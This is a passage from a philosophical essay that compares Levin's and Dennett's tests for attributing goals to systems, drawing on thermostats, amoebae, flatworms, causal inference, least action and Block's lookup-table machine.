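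It is hard to justify both views by a single standard. Levin judged the thermos by whether a goal model does better than its rivals, and the ball fails that test. Newton's laws and the shape of the slope already give the ball's path, and assuming that it wants to be at the bottom helps neither to predict that path nor to design a better roller coaster. He judged the ball only by whether it does something useful by itself, and the thermos passes that test, since it can keep a hiker's tea hot from six in the morning until noon with nobody managing it.

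A change of mind doesn't explain the difference, because the 2022 paper contains both the thermos example and the claim that "a kind of minimal goal-directedness permeates all of physics". Levin could reply that he denied the thermos *knowledge* and granted the ball a *goal*, and that a system may have a goal without knowledge. Then the thermos presumably has a nano-goal too, but it isn't clear which one. If systems aim at wherever their energy gradients lead, the tea aims to reach the temperature of the air, which the flask hinders. If they aim at whatever an engineer can leave them to do, the flask has the opposite goal of keeping the tea hot.

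Levin and Resnik, by contrast, write that a system needs at least persistence and plasticity to have any degree of intelligence, and that a thermostat has both but a lump of granite or a diamond does not. A granite boulder rolls down a hill much as a bowling ball does. This doesn't flatly contradict the laboratory's answer, which is about goals rather than intelligence, but Levin and Resnik also write that the less advanced forms of pursuing a goal involve persistence and plasticity.

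Unlike Nagel's, their definition of plasticity requires that the system's goal can be changed. This is a good reason to treat the thermostat and the ball differently. Someone can turn a thermostat's dial and leave it to reach the new temperature by itself. To make a ball end up somewhere else, they have to reshape the hill or push the ball, because the ball stores no destination that anyone could reset. An engineer has a practical interest in this difference, but not in least action.

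Levin wants to ascribe a goal even to the ball because of how people develop. Every person develops gradually from a single cell, and if the cell has no goals and the person does, somebody has to say when they appeared. He would rather say that there was always a little goal-directedness. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, he describes physics as our name for systems that at least seem to suit a very simple, low-agency model. On that reading, saying that the ball has a goal restates Newtonian mechanics in other words, which does no harm as long as nobody counts it as a success for goal models. But the argument from gradual development doesn't require the ball to have a goal, because something can increase gradually from zero. A beach rises gradually from the sea, with no sharp point at which it becomes a hill, yet its height at the waterline is zero.

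A verdict is therefore informative about a system only if the test keeps the comparison with rival models. The thermos and the ball both fail that comparison, and the mouse passes.

### Pre-invention

Levin's laboratory proposes to judge ways of thinking by "pre-invention" as well as by prediction. A framework predicts when people can use it to work out what existing systems will do, and pre-invents when it leads them to discoveries and abilities they would not otherwise have had. Another version of this answer, from Tufts University, instead judges a framework by how far it gives rise to "novel research programs". That standard is much easier to meet, since people can start any number of research programmes that produce no discoveries, so the pre-invention standard is better.

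This view stems from Levin's impatience with explanations after the fact. He and Resnik compare them to epicycles, the extra circles astronomers added to make the Earth-centred model fit their observations. They admit that their alternative has a drawback, because fruitfulness shows only over decades. A biologist who must decide this year how to treat a tissue can't wait that long, so Levin and Resnik recommend efficiency of control as an earlier sign.

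Levin's laboratory uses the Game of Life to illustrate the value of looking ahead. Dennett had used gliders to show how much calculation a good description saves. Levin argues that without the idea of a glider, nobody would have thought of building a computer out of streams of them. The idea helps people think of things to make, even though it adds nothing to what the rule can predict in principle. This extends Dennett's argument, but it supports less than Levin needs. Gliders do not want anything, so the example shows only that it is useful to describe a system above the level of its smallest parts. The gas laws, which Levin also cites, show the same thing, since physicists found them without tracking single molecules. The case for goals in particular has to rest chiefly on the regeneration experiments that Levin credits to his framework.

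Dennett also recommended intervening on a system. In the interview with Challenger, he suggested trying to give it a false belief, because the mistake it then makes reveals what information it was using. He called this "behaviourism on steroids", but he saw it as a way of getting a first picture of the machinery, and said that in the end "we want to get to mechanism". This fits his 1971 description of a loan that the scientist must repay. Levin is happy for someone to find the mechanism, but by his standard a biologist who can reliably get a tissue to build something has succeeded even if no one ever finds it.

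Bourrat and Barron, who are outside the partnership, also accept some of these benefits. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (2026), they agree that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter, take less computation and help researchers frame hypotheses about how something works, but warn that such explanations risk leaving things out. Those hypotheses are still about mechanism, so Bourrat and Barron's position is closer to Dennett's use of the strategy than to Levin's.

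### Protocols and observers

Levin differs most from Dennett on what a claim about goals means. His laboratory holds that "cognitive claims are just engineering protocol claims". On this view, someone who says that a dog has goals is recommending a way of dealing with dogs and estimating how much one can leave to them. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Levin extends this to mechanistic language. Someone who calls the dog a machine is also proposing a set of tools, though a different one, rather than stating what the dog is.

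The laboratory gives two rules for choosing among such proposals, a sentence apart, as though they were the same. The first sets a system's level of cognition at the *highest* level that it is helpful to attribute to it, and the second sets it at the level of the *most efficient* model. The electrician who said that lightning wants to find the best way to ground got some help from that description, so the first rule attributes a small desire to lightning. The second rule attributes no desire to it if ordinary electrical theory protects the pump with less trouble. Since nearly any attribution helps somebody a little, the second rule is safer.

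Under either rule, the verdict depends on who is judging the system, and Levin accepts this. He writes that a level of cognition belongs to the interactions an observer can have with a system, and that anyone who estimates a system's intelligence is also taking an intelligence test. An observer may not know what problem the system is solving, or may be unable to give it a new one. For instance, biologists who used a well-known "master" gene to induce eyes in frog embryos found that only one region at the front could make them. Levin's laboratory, working with tissue that had the same abilities, reports that electrical signals can induce eyes almost anywhere, even in gut tissue.

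It follows that a failed search for interventions cannot show that a system has no goals. A biologist who tries for ten years to train a tissue and fails has shown only that those methods do not train it. The failure is evidence against goals, and it grows stronger as more skilled people try more methods, but it is never conclusive. Yet Levin and Resnik also insist that people who deny a system some capacity must argue from experiments. The thermos suggests that they could do so by pointing to the success of a model that doesn't assume goals. The case against a thermos having goals rests on thermodynamics, which is easy to apply and explains everything anybody wants from a flask, rather than on a failed attempt to train one. Nobody has a model of that kind for an embryo. Until somebody does, a sceptic can fairly say that an embryo's goals remain unproved, which is a weaker claim than that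 it has none.

Levin gives two main reasons for accepting that the verdict varies between observers. The first is that people with different jobs need different models of the same thing. An orthopaedic surgeon should treat a patient's body as a machine to be worked on with hammers and chisels, while a psychoanalyst should treat the same patient as a free agent in search of meaning, and neither model is the only correct one. The second is that hybrids make it impossible to divide the world into things with minds and things without. Engineers can already join living cells to robots, and Levin argues that no percentage of living cells could mark the point at which the robot starts to have real preferences. He denies that this makes every approach acceptable, because each still has to work when somebody tries it.

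Neither reason quite shows that whether a system has goals depends on the observer. A surgeon can set a broken leg without denying that the patient has goals, and shouldn't deny it, because the patient has to agree to stay off the leg for six weeks. Different jobs just call for attention to different facts about the patient. Hybrids show that the boundary is vague, but a vague boundary can still rest on facts that don't depend on the observer. Baldness has no exact cutoff either, yet the number of hairs on a man's head is the same whoever is looking.

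Levin sometimes writes as if observers can be right or wrong about a system's agency. He warns that they *under-estimate* cells, and calls the detection of agency fallible. In the 2022 paper he explains that treating systems as minded often improves control "by recognizing the true features of the systems with which we interact". If a system's agency were only what a particular observer could do with it, a tissue would have little agency for an observer who found no way to train it, and that observer would have made no mistake. And if someone invented a cheap implant for steering pigeons by their neurons, anyone who owned one would have less reason to credit pigeons with goals, although nothing about pigeons had changed.

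Levin would do better with a weaker kind of relativity, like that of solubility. Salt dissolves in water but not in olive oil, and this is true even if someone has only ever tried oil. Similarly, whether rewards will train a tissue depends on which rewards an experimenter can offer, but there can be a fact about whether each reward would work before anyone tries it. Levin could then still warn that a failed search proves little, because the experimenter may not yet have found what works. But this would bring him back toward Dennett, who held that a pattern can be there whether or not anyone has found it.

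## What Levin and Dennett argued together

Levin and Dennett, who both worked at Tufts, published the essay *Cognition all the way down* in the online magazine *Aeon* in October 2020. In it, they urge biologists to see cells, tissues and organisms as "agents with agendas (even if unthinking ones)". Their opening argument is about discovery, while some of the others concern prediction and some concern control.

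Levin and Dennett write that biologists explain what cells and proteins do in terms of their smaller parts. Biologists will say that a mechanism has a function, such as copying DNA, but not that it has reasons. When psychologists abandoned behaviourism and began to study beliefs and desires, biologists accepted that people and some animals have minds, but not that sea squirts, plants or microbes do. They still spoke of selfish genes and of antibodies seeking their targets, but only as metaphors for students and the public.

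Levin and Dennett think this caution now keeps biologists from "the most promising hypotheses", just as behaviourism kept psychologists from explaining people's behaviour by their hopes and fears. They recall the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser asking Skinner, "You think we shouldn't anthropomorphise people?" The joke works for psychology but not for cells, because people are the only case in which nobody can object to human terms.

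Levin and Dennett write that treating parts of organisms as agents "is risky, but the payoff in insight can be large" (quoted in *Why Imagining "Cognition All the Way Down" Does Nothing to Explain Morphogenesis*, a 2022 post on Future and Cosmos, a blog hostile to the essay). But they also admit that thinking of small mechanisms *as if* they were agents has often led to insights already, so a biologist could have the insights and keep the "as if". *The beginnings of purpose* (2020), a more sympathetic post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, sees no drawback to such a disclaimer.

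Levin and Dennett's argument requires that treating talk of cell memory as a metaphor hinders research. Perhaps it does, since someone who thinks a cell remembers only metaphorically has little reason to spend a year finding out what it remembers. But this is a claim about biologists, and evidence for it would have to come from the history of their research. Levin has not always objected to calling such language metaphorical. In the interview with Challenger, he called talk of what groups of cells know "an entirely proper use of a metaphor" because it leads to predictions people can test.

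Levin and Dennett answer the worry that goals are unscientific by arguing that engineers have had a practical science of machines with purposes since the 1940s and 1950s, and that biology is itself a kind of reverse engineering. This answers the objection, but it doesn't show that any particular cell has a goal. People doing reverse engineering mostly ask what a part is *for*, which is a question for the design stance. An anatomist can work out that a heart valve stops blood from flowing backwards without supposing that the valve wants anything.

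Levin and Dennett introduce prediction with a shorter version of Levin's example of the mouse on the hill. As SelfAwarePatterns summarises it, the laws of physics give a good idea of what an electron will do but are much less useful for predicting what a mouse will do.

### Agents that understand nothing

Levin and Dennett write that agents "need not be conscious, need not understand, need not have minds". But agents must have a structure that lets them use information to perform tasks, starting with self-preservation, which requires energy and the ability to adjust to local conditions. Cells, tissues, organs and whole animals can all be agents in this sense. Dennett calls the ability to perform tasks without understanding them "competence without comprehension".

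On this account, whether a system is an agent doesn't depend on observers, so a cell could be an agent even if nobody had managed to predict or steer it. The account also seems narrower than the cybernetics the essay appeals to. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful, but such a torpedo destroys itself when it hits its target. If an agent must look after itself, the torpedo isn't one, and neither is a household thermostat, which does nothing to secure its own electricity supply.

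The blog Future and Cosmos objects that these are "agents that aren't really agents", and that applying "cognition" to things no more cognitive than a stone is an abuse of language. The complaint about words has some force, because most people take an agent to have a mind. But the comparison ignores that the agents in the definition use information to do things, which a stone does not. The blog also argues that even fully conscious cells could not explain how a body forms, because cells in the womb know nothing of the world outside, where the baby will need its lungs and legs. Levin and Dennett would agree that the cells don't know this. They credit natural selection with fitting the body to that world, and a goal model of an embryo describes what the cells work toward without explaining how they came to work toward it.

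Levin and Dennett use a fantasy about a model car to illustrate that organisms get built without an intelligent builder to read the instructions. The car arrives as hundreds of unlabelled parts, with a slip of paper telling the buyer to boil them in a large kettle and stir. Within a few hours, the tumbling water has brought every bolt to its hole and the car runs. Mind Matters' *Are Our Minds Just an Extension of the Minds of Our Cells?* (2020) reprints the story to attack it, objecting that real cars need a great many people to make them, but the story is meant to be preposterous.

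A better objection is that the parts in the kettle have no goals. They drift until they happen to fit, and the shapes of the tabs and slots fully explain the result. The story shows that complicated things could assemble themselves, but not that this requires agents. To show that, the story would need something to go wrong and the parts to correct it. If somebody had glued a wheel to the roof, for instance, the parts would have to work it loose and put it on the axle.

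### Bricks and anthills

Levin and Dennett's argument about control is that biologists who think too mechanistically will halt bioengineering. According to the summary in El Dispensador's *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020), they say that cells already "decide" where to go, which signals to release and what to stick to. An engineer who treats cells as "dumb bricks to be micromanaged" will fail to make working organs, and won't know which genes to edit to grow one for a transplant.

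An engineer who wants to make a kidney by editing genes has to work backwards. Knowing what each gene does may let the engineer predict the effect of changing it, but finding the changes that would produce a kidney means searching an enormous number of possible sets. If cells will build a kidney once they receive the right signal, the engineer only has to find that signal. Experiments are needed to find out whether they will. Even if gene editing fails, that doesn't show that a goal model is necessary, just as the pigeon trainer's success didn't.

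Levin and Dennett also propose ranking agents on a continuum by the scale of what they work toward, an idea Levin calls a cognitive light cone. They reject the view that humans have real goals and everything else has only "as if" goals. A single cell keeps conditions steady in a region about its own size, with little memory or anticipation. Tissues, brains and anthills can remember and pursue larger things, and small agents can join into networks with goals that none of them has alone.

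The ranking assumes that the systems have goals and that someone has identified them, so it cannot replace a test. It may also work badly outside biology. SelfAwarePatterns points out that machines can take in information from all over the world more easily than they can use what is right in front of them, while the opposite is true of a worm.

Levin and Dennett say in the essay that looking at the scale of goals lets people ignore a system's materials and the "backstory" of its construction. That suits Levin better than Dennett. For Dennett, a creature's evolutionary history entitles an observer to assume that it has the desires it ought to have. In the interview with Challenger, Levin described living things that his group had made from frog skin, which move and act together although evolution never selected them for that behaviour. He wanted to know where the goals of such a collective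 come from. Someone using Dennett's strategy would face a practical problem before that, because without a history it is much harder to say in advance what the thing ought to want. They would have to watch it first, and then avoid inventing a desire to fit what it did, as one could for the lectern.

### Mistakes and false beliefs

When Challenger asked what agency looks like in a cell, Dennett said his method was to provoke mistakes by straining the system or moving things around. If the system never went wrong, he said, we would be baffled about how it works.

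A toilet cistern is a simple example of the method. Suppose somebody guesses that the inlet valve responds to the height of the float, and ties the float up while the tank is empty. The tank stays empty, as one would expect if the cistern "wanted" a full tank and "believed" it had one. Cutting the supply pipe also leaves the tank empty, but only by breaking the system, so it doesn't show what information controls the valve. If the tank had filled despite the tied float, the investigator would have had to test another guess, perhaps that the valve responds to the weight of the water.

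Tying up the float is a perturbation, an intervention that leaves the cistern's supposed goal unchanged. But Dennett would use it to test a prediction. In this approach, the investigator asks what the system can tell apart and whether it "knows" where it is. Dennett said work by people such as David Marr and Allen Newell, who studied vision and problem-solving, had made the approach standard in cognitive science.

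Levin took up the suggestion. He proposed to see whether a group of cells would make a mistake, and described flatworms that regrow with two heads after his team alters an electrical pattern in their tissue. But he then called that pattern a setpoint and a memory of what a correct worm looks like. Holding a candle to a thermostat gives it a false reading, while turning its dial changes its setpoint, and Levin's description fits turning the dial. Later in the conversation he spoke of having rewritten "the target of the intentions" of the cells. Yet he also spoke of tricking the system by manipulating its information, which sounds more like using the candle.

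The cistern shows why it is easy to confuse the two. A householder who wants to save water can bend the arm that holds the float, so that the valve shuts when the tank is two-thirds full. One might say that the cistern now wants less water, or equally that it still wants a full tank and wrongly believes it has one. Both goal models predict the same water level, so the householder has no reason to care which is right. Dennett's investigator does, because the models suggest different mechanisms. A thermostat has a separate dial that holds the desired value, whereas the cistern has only the arm, which both measures the water level and determines where it stops.

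### How far apart they were

In their conversation, Dennett seemed to use goal models as a way to find the mechanism, while Levin seemed to regard them as the best level from which to control a system. Dennett said that questions about goals and beliefs gave a "preliminary picture" of the mechanism he was after. When they discussed competition between cells, he explained that a good way to make something control itself is to have two processes work against each other. Levin said that his group does not know how to make a two-headed worm but the cells do, so one only has to convince them to build it.

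Other remarks fit less well. Levin's group convinced the worms with drugs that switch particular electrical processes on and off, which required quite detailed knowledge of those processes. Levin also said that biologists should find the mechanisms that take measurements, store memories and make decisions, but he objected to the assumption that biochemistry is the natural place to stop. He argued that people who ask for a reductionist explanation don't want one in terms of quantum physics, so they too have chosen a level. Dennett said that nobody will make sense of a machine with trillions of moving parts by going through it part by part, and that we have to look for higher levels. He thought that a mechanism and a pattern of beliefs could both be real, so he didn't need to discard the goal model once he had found the mechanism.

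The reading is therefore right that Dennett next wanted to know how a system manages to be competent, while Levin wanted to get it to build something. It would go too far to say that Dennett considered goal models temporary or that Levin considered mechanisms optional. Neither contradicted the other in the interview, and Dennett invited Levin to correct him.

One of Levin's own examples raises a difficulty for his side. He mentioned a bacterium that lives on flatworms and has evolved a way to interfere with how they determine where heads go, so that too many of the bacteria can produce worms with several heads. Levin compared this to what bioengineers attempt, but the bacterium does it without a model of anybody's goals. Natural selection presumably had a very long time to find this method, and a biologist has far less, so a goal model could still save the biologist effort. The control test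 depends on that saving, because control alone is possible without a goal model.

### Measuring how well a system searches

In 2025, after Dennett's death, Levin published a sequel, *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, in the philosophy journal *Synthese* with Robert Chis-Ciure, a consciousness researcher at the University of Sussex. They respond to sceptics who say that words such as "learning" and "memory" become metaphors when biologists apply them to cells, and propose a measurement to use instead.

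They treat a system as searching a *problem space*, an idea that Newell and Herbert Simon had developed for human problem-solving. To describe one, an investigator lists the states the system can be in, including the goal, and the moves between them, with the cost of each. The description also includes which moves are impossible, how the system evaluates a state and how far ahead it looks. The measure, *K*, compares the system with something that moves at random in the same space:

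*K* = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

τ_blind is the average effort needed to reach the goal by random moves, and τ_agent is the average effort the system itself needs. Random guesses at a three-digit padlock take 1,000 attempts on average. A thief who can feel the wheels click and needs ten attempts has a *K* of log₁₀(1,000/10), which is 2. A *K* of 0 means the system does no better than chance, and each additional point means it needs a tenth as much effort to reach the goal.

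One of the paper's cases is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls toward the source of a chemical called cyclic AMP. It has to travel about ten times its own length, or 100 micrometres. Without a chemical trail the cell wanders, and its measured rate of spreading, *D*, is 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate the time for a blind search as the distance squared divided by *D*, which gives a range from 10,000/40 = 250 minutes to 10,000/30 = 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They give the time with a trail as about 100 seconds. The blind search therefore takes about 150 to 200 times as long, so *K* is between log₁₀(150) = 2.18 and log₁₀(200) = 2.30.

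The authors note that a different standard formula for the random walk would halve the blind time and lower *K* to about 1.9 or 2. The figure of 100 seconds also looks doubtful. Elsewhere they say that the cell puts out a protrusion of about 3 micrometres roughly every 15 seconds. Even if it advanced in a straight line by the full length of each protrusion, it would take 500 seconds to cover the distance, and *K* would be about 1.5 or 1.6. The amoeba would then do 30 to 40 times better than chance, so the general conclusion still holds.

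The other case is much more sensitive to its assumptions. Barium chloride makes the heads of flatworms disintegrate, but the worms grow new heads that tolerate it, and the process takes 37 days. About 2,700 gene transcripts differ in the new heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires one particular combination of ten of these changes, and that 100,000 stem cells each try a combination every 30 hours. Trying them all would take some 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, which gives a *K* of about 21. They call this a conservative estimate. But if three changes were enough, there would be only about 3.3 billion combinations. The same calculation would then give roughly 3.5 × 10⁹ seconds, and *K* would fall to 3. Nobody has shown how many changes the worms need, or how many different combinations would work.

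Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that *K* is only as good as the random search used as its baseline, and regard it as a virtue that investigators have to state their assumptions. But the question of agency depends on one of those assumptions. On a slope a hundred steps long with a wall at the top, someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to go up or down at each step will need 10,000 steps on average to get from the top to the bottom. A ball needs 100, so its *K* is 2, about the same as the amoeba's. Chis-Ciure and Levin could reply that the random walker must obey the same physical constraints as the ball. If these rule out rolling uphill, the walker can only go down too, and the ball's *K* is 0. But then an investigator has to decide whether going downhill is a constraint on the ball or its policy before calculating *K*, which is Nagel's problem with the marble again.

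*K* also differs from both Dennett's test and Levin's because both terms in its formula measure resources the system uses, such as the amoeba's time or energy. A person who can't predict where the amoeba will go next and Nozick's Martians, who can calculate it exactly, should get the same *K* from the same problem space. Observers affect the result only by choosing that space, including the goal. If an observer chose a spot behind the amoeba as its goal and the amoeba crawled steadily away from that spot, it would score worse than chance.

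This is surprising, because the same paper says that claims about cognition are relative to an observer and concern how well particular ways of interacting with a system work. It cites Dennett's intentional stance in support, and treats "prediction, control, and fecundity" in driving discoveries as the final test. A measure that followed from this would compare how much work different methods require of the investigator. For prediction, it could compare the work of forecasting the amoeba's path from its chemistry with the work of forecasting it equally accurately from the cell's supposed goal. For control, it could compare the work of using a fine glass needle to push the amoeba to a chosen spot with the work of releasing cyclic AMP there and waiting. If someone invented an effortless way to push amoebas around, the second method would lose its advantage, but the amoeba's *K* would stay the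 same.

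## Where the two tests give different answers

Two models of a system can match all of its observed behavior equally well and still predict different results when someone intervenes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes this as the difference between seeing and doing. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's scheme, gives the example of a shop where customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Past sales are enough to predict that a basket with toothpaste is more likely to contain floss. But they can't alone show what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, because customers would react to the new prices and the records contain no such reactions.

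Pearl writes P(*y* | *x*) for the probability of *y* when an observer sees *x*, and P(*y* | do(*x*)) for the probability of *y* when someone makes *x* happen. To work out the second from a causal model, one removes whatever normally determines *x*, sets *x* to a fixed value and leaves the rest of the model alone. The two probabilities can lead to opposite conclusions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary drug whose takers have a survival rate 43 percentage points higher than other patients. Yet if an official gave it to everyone, only 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if no one took it. The drug does more harm than good overall, but its takers had survived more often because doctors were choosing the patients who stood to gain from it.

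In a simpler example of theirs, half of all patients take a drug, half recover, and the records show no connection between the two. One explanation is that the drug does nothing. Another is that there are four equally common kinds of patient. Some take the drug and would have recovered anyway, some take it and wouldn't recover either way, some don't take it and would recover either way, and some don't take it and don't recover, but would have if they had taken it. Both explanations produce the same records. If a doctor now gives the drug to everyone, half will recover under the first explanation and three-quarters under the second.

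Bareinboim and colleagues prove that every causal model has such a rival, which fits the same observations perfectly but gives a different effect for some intervention. Longer records don't help, because both models fit those equally well. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) use different mathematics to reach a similar result, that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a vanishingly small class of models. But Bareinboim and colleagues stress that people can often work out the effect of an intervention from observations if they also know something about the mechanism.

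### A heater, a timer and a sealed thermostat

A goal model can have a rival of this kind. Suppose that it is 0°C outside, and that a heater warms a room by 6 degrees an hour while it is on. The room loses a fixed fraction of its warmth every hour, which we can call the leak rate. Over a whole night the gains and losses balance, so

mean room temperature = 6 × share of time the heater is on ÷ leak rate

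With a leak rate of 0.1, a room at 20°C loses 2 degrees an hour. The heater offsets this loss by running a third of the time, since 6 × ⅓ ÷ 0.1 = 20.

On Monday night a thermostat set to 20 runs the heater, and somebody logs every time it switches on or off. On Tuesday they replace it with a timer that replays the log. If the weather is the same, the room will be equally warm at every minute of both nights, and nobody could tell the devices apart from records of the temperature and the heater. Now put the timer in a thermostat's casing, with a dial and a sensor that connect to nothing, and add a third device, a thermostat that the factory set to 20 and sealed without a dial. The mean room temperatures are:

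| Intervention | Thermostat | Timer | Sealed thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20°C | 20°C | 20°C |
| Open a window (leak rate 0.2) | 20°C | 10°C | 20°C |
| Turn the dial to 23 | 23°C | 20°C | No dial |
| Warm the sensor by 3°C | 17°C | 20°C | 17°C |

When the window opens, the thermostat runs the heater two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, and the room stays at 20 degrees. The timer still runs the heater one-third of the time, so the room falls to 10 degrees.

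Nobody can reset the sealed thermostat's goal. If the control test counted only goal-changing interventions, this device would fail it, although it responds to an open window exactly as the ordinary thermostat does. But its owner can still use the goal model to change the room's temperature. A warm pad taped to the sensor makes it read 3 degrees too high, so the room cools to 17. Someone who thought the device was a timer would have no reason to try the pad.

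If the weather had varied more, an observer could have told the timer from the thermostat without an experiment. On a night at −5°C, the timer's room would average 15°C, while the thermostat's would stay at 20°C. An observer who assumes that heaters don't affect the weather can treat a cold night as if someone had imposed it. Dennett's observer can therefore learn something about a mouse without a laboratory, by watching how it responds to the many cats and blocked holes it meets in ordinary life.

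Opening the window distinguishes a thermostat from a timer, but it doesn't favor a goal model of the thermostat over a mechanical one. Anyone who knows about the bending metal strip will also predict 20 degrees, so the two models predict equally well here.

A goal model sometimes predicts behavior in ordinary surroundings but fails under intervention. Okasha describes *Portia*, a spider that hunts by making detours. It scans the terrain before setting off and keeps going when an obstacle hides the prey, so it seems to have planned a route. Experiments show that it instead chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about whether it can see horizontal lines. In ordinary surroundings, this rule leads it to its prey, just as a plan would. But an experimenter who knows the rule can send the spider the wrong way by adding or removing a horizontal line, without moving the prey. One can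 still say that the spider is after the prey, but the richer goal model, in which it has worked out how to get there, fails.

### How much of the control test is prediction

Dennett's test allows predictions about the results of interventions. Suppose we score models on how well they predict the room temperature after someone opens a window, turns the dial or warms the sensor, as well as on nights when nobody intervenes. Anyone who can predict the temperature in each case also knows how to get 17 degrees, because they can pick the intervention that produces it. The predictive test then covers much of what the control test covers.

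An engineer who wants to grow a kidney by editing genes has to search through the possible edits, even with a model that predicts the result of each one perfectly. Twenty optional edits give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, and a perfect simulation that took a minute for each would need about two years to check them all. A less accurate model that describes the cells as pursuing a goal might help the engineer find a way to grow the kidney sooner.

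Scoring models on a list of interventions also fails to measure how well they help people discover new ones, because someone has to draw up the list first. If nobody thinks of warming the sensor, a model that would have led someone to try it gets no credit for that.

Good prediction also doesn't guarantee that anyone can intervene on the system. An astronomer can calculate that the Moon's tidal force on Earth would be eight times as strong if the Moon were half as far away, but can't move the Moon.

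There are also claims about goals that neither test can settle. Pearl's third layer, above seeing and doing, concerns what would have happened on a particular occasion. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a drug that makes no difference in any trial, with half the patients recovering whether they take it or not. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and kill the other half, who would have recovered without it. No trial can distinguish these possibilities, because nobody can give a patient the drug and withhold it at the same time. Likewise, no experiment alone can establish that this mouse would have gone left today if it hadn't seen the cat. Tests on other mice, or on the same mouse tomorrow, support the claim only if we assume that those cases are like this one in the ways that matter.

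### Least action

The least-action laws, which Levin's laboratory cites for its bowling balls, do make motion sound goal-directed. Throw a ball straight up and catch it two seconds later at the same height. Newton's laws say that it rose 4.9 metres. The principle of least action gives the same answer by comparing whole paths. The action of a path is the ball's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the time of flight. Suppose that after *t* seconds the ball's height is *a* × *t* × (2 − *t*), so that it starts and finishes in the hand and rises *a* metres in between. For each kilogram of ball, the action is then

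4/3 × (*a*² − 9.8*a*)

This is zero if the ball never leaves the hand or if it rises 9.8 metres. It is lowest, about −32, when *a* is 4.9, the height in metres that the ball actually reaches.

The physicist who calculates the ball's path of least action has to supply the place and time of arrival, so the calculation doesn't show that the ball aims for the hand. If somebody knocks the ball aside, it doesn't return to the hand. It follows another path of least action to wherever it lands, and the physicist puts the new landing place into the calculation.

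Newton's laws and the action principle follow from each other here, so neither predicts better, and the ball normally fails the predictive test. The result might change if saving effort is enough to pass. For a pendulum that hangs from another pendulum, physicists usually work with the action because it spares them from calculating the forces in the rods. Dennett could reply that this saving doesn't come from treating the pendulum as rational, since nobody asks what it has noticed or what it ought to want.

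The ball fails the control test too. It has no sensor to deceive, and Newton's laws are enough to work out how a change in the slope or in gravity would alter its path. The laboratory's roller-coaster builder doesn't need the principle of least action either, since people were letting things roll downhill long before anyone formulated it.

The principle of least action has been more useful for discovery. Richard Feynman built a formulation of quantum mechanics on the action, and physicists still use it productively. If we judged a way of thinking only by the research it led to, as Levin sometimes suggests, this would count in favour of ascribing goals to physical systems. But Feynman's success came from the mathematics of whole paths, and it would have been the same if nobody had ever compared a ball to something that wants to reach a destination.

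### Organisms that maximise fitness

Evolutionary biologists often write as though an organism had one overall goal, to survive and reproduce. Okasha gives the example of a female rat that kills her malformed pups. A biologist may say that she knows they won't live and doesn't want to waste resources on them. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, supposedly because they want the queen's offspring to be raised instead. Okasha doesn't think a bee really wants this. Its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid, so "goal" here has to mean the behaviour's evolutionary function.

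These goal models can still predict well. Veit quotes the economist Ken Binmore's remark that insects can hardly be said to think, yet game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, somehow predicts their behaviour. A biologist can often work out what would benefit an animal before observing its behaviour, which is what Dennett asks for.

Suppose the payoff changed because a vet could save every malformed pup. A rat that wanted surviving offspring, and knew about the vet, would stop killing malformed pups. But if the real rat reacts to how a pup looks or smells, she will go on killing pups the vet could have saved. In that case, the goal model predicts her behaviour in the conditions where it evolved, but fails when the payoff changes.

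The same model can be a good guide to intervention over many generations. If a fishery takes most of the large fish, waiting to breed becomes less advantageous, so we should expect the population to evolve to breed younger. A manager who wanted to prevent this could let the large fish go. The change happens through natural selection, without any individual fish changing its plans. Whether fitness-maximising organisms pass the control test therefore depends on whether someone is trying to steer one animal now or a population over many generations.

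The goal model also suggests experiments that deceive an organism's sensors. If workers spare the queen's eggs and eat each other's, something must allow them to tell the eggs apart. The model doesn't identify this cue, but it gives an experimenter a reason to look for it and predicts that workers should treat an egg with the wrong mark as if it were the other kind. Larry Wright's artificial light for plankton is an experiment of this kind. Goal models can therefore suggest new experiments, but a mechanistic model is needed to identify the cue, such as a smell or light.

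Dennett can accept this because he thinks natural selection makes such predictions work. Levin could say that the bee's more immediate goals, which an experimenter can influence today, are a better place to start. Okasha adds a condition that should matter to both, which he calls unity of purpose. An organism can be treated as an agent only if its traits have all evolved to serve the same end. In one species of fruit fly, some males carry genes on the X chromosome that destroy sperm bearing a Y. These males produce far fewer viable sperm, which is bad for the fly but good for that X chromosome. Anyone who assumes that every part of the fly serves its reproduction will find this baffling. Organisms mostly suppress such conflicts, and Okasha thinks this is why describing them as agents captures a real pattern.

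### The lookup table and the puppet

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations only by looking up its replies. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the reply stored there. If people had only 1,000 things to say at each turn, a conversation of 20 turns would require about 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, entries, billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. Block thought the machine would pass for an intelligent person but be about as intelligent as a toaster.

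Suppose the programmers of a lookup-table machine have given it the replies of a keen gardener. The machine passes the predictive test, because a goal model predicts its replies with far less computation than reading the table would take. It also seems to pass the control test, because anyone at the keyboard can steer it much as they would steer a gardener. If they tell it, falsely, that a frost is coming, it will advise them to cover the tomatoes. If they promise it a rare tulip in return for a limerick, it may well produce one, and a good argument could make it retract its advice about pruning.

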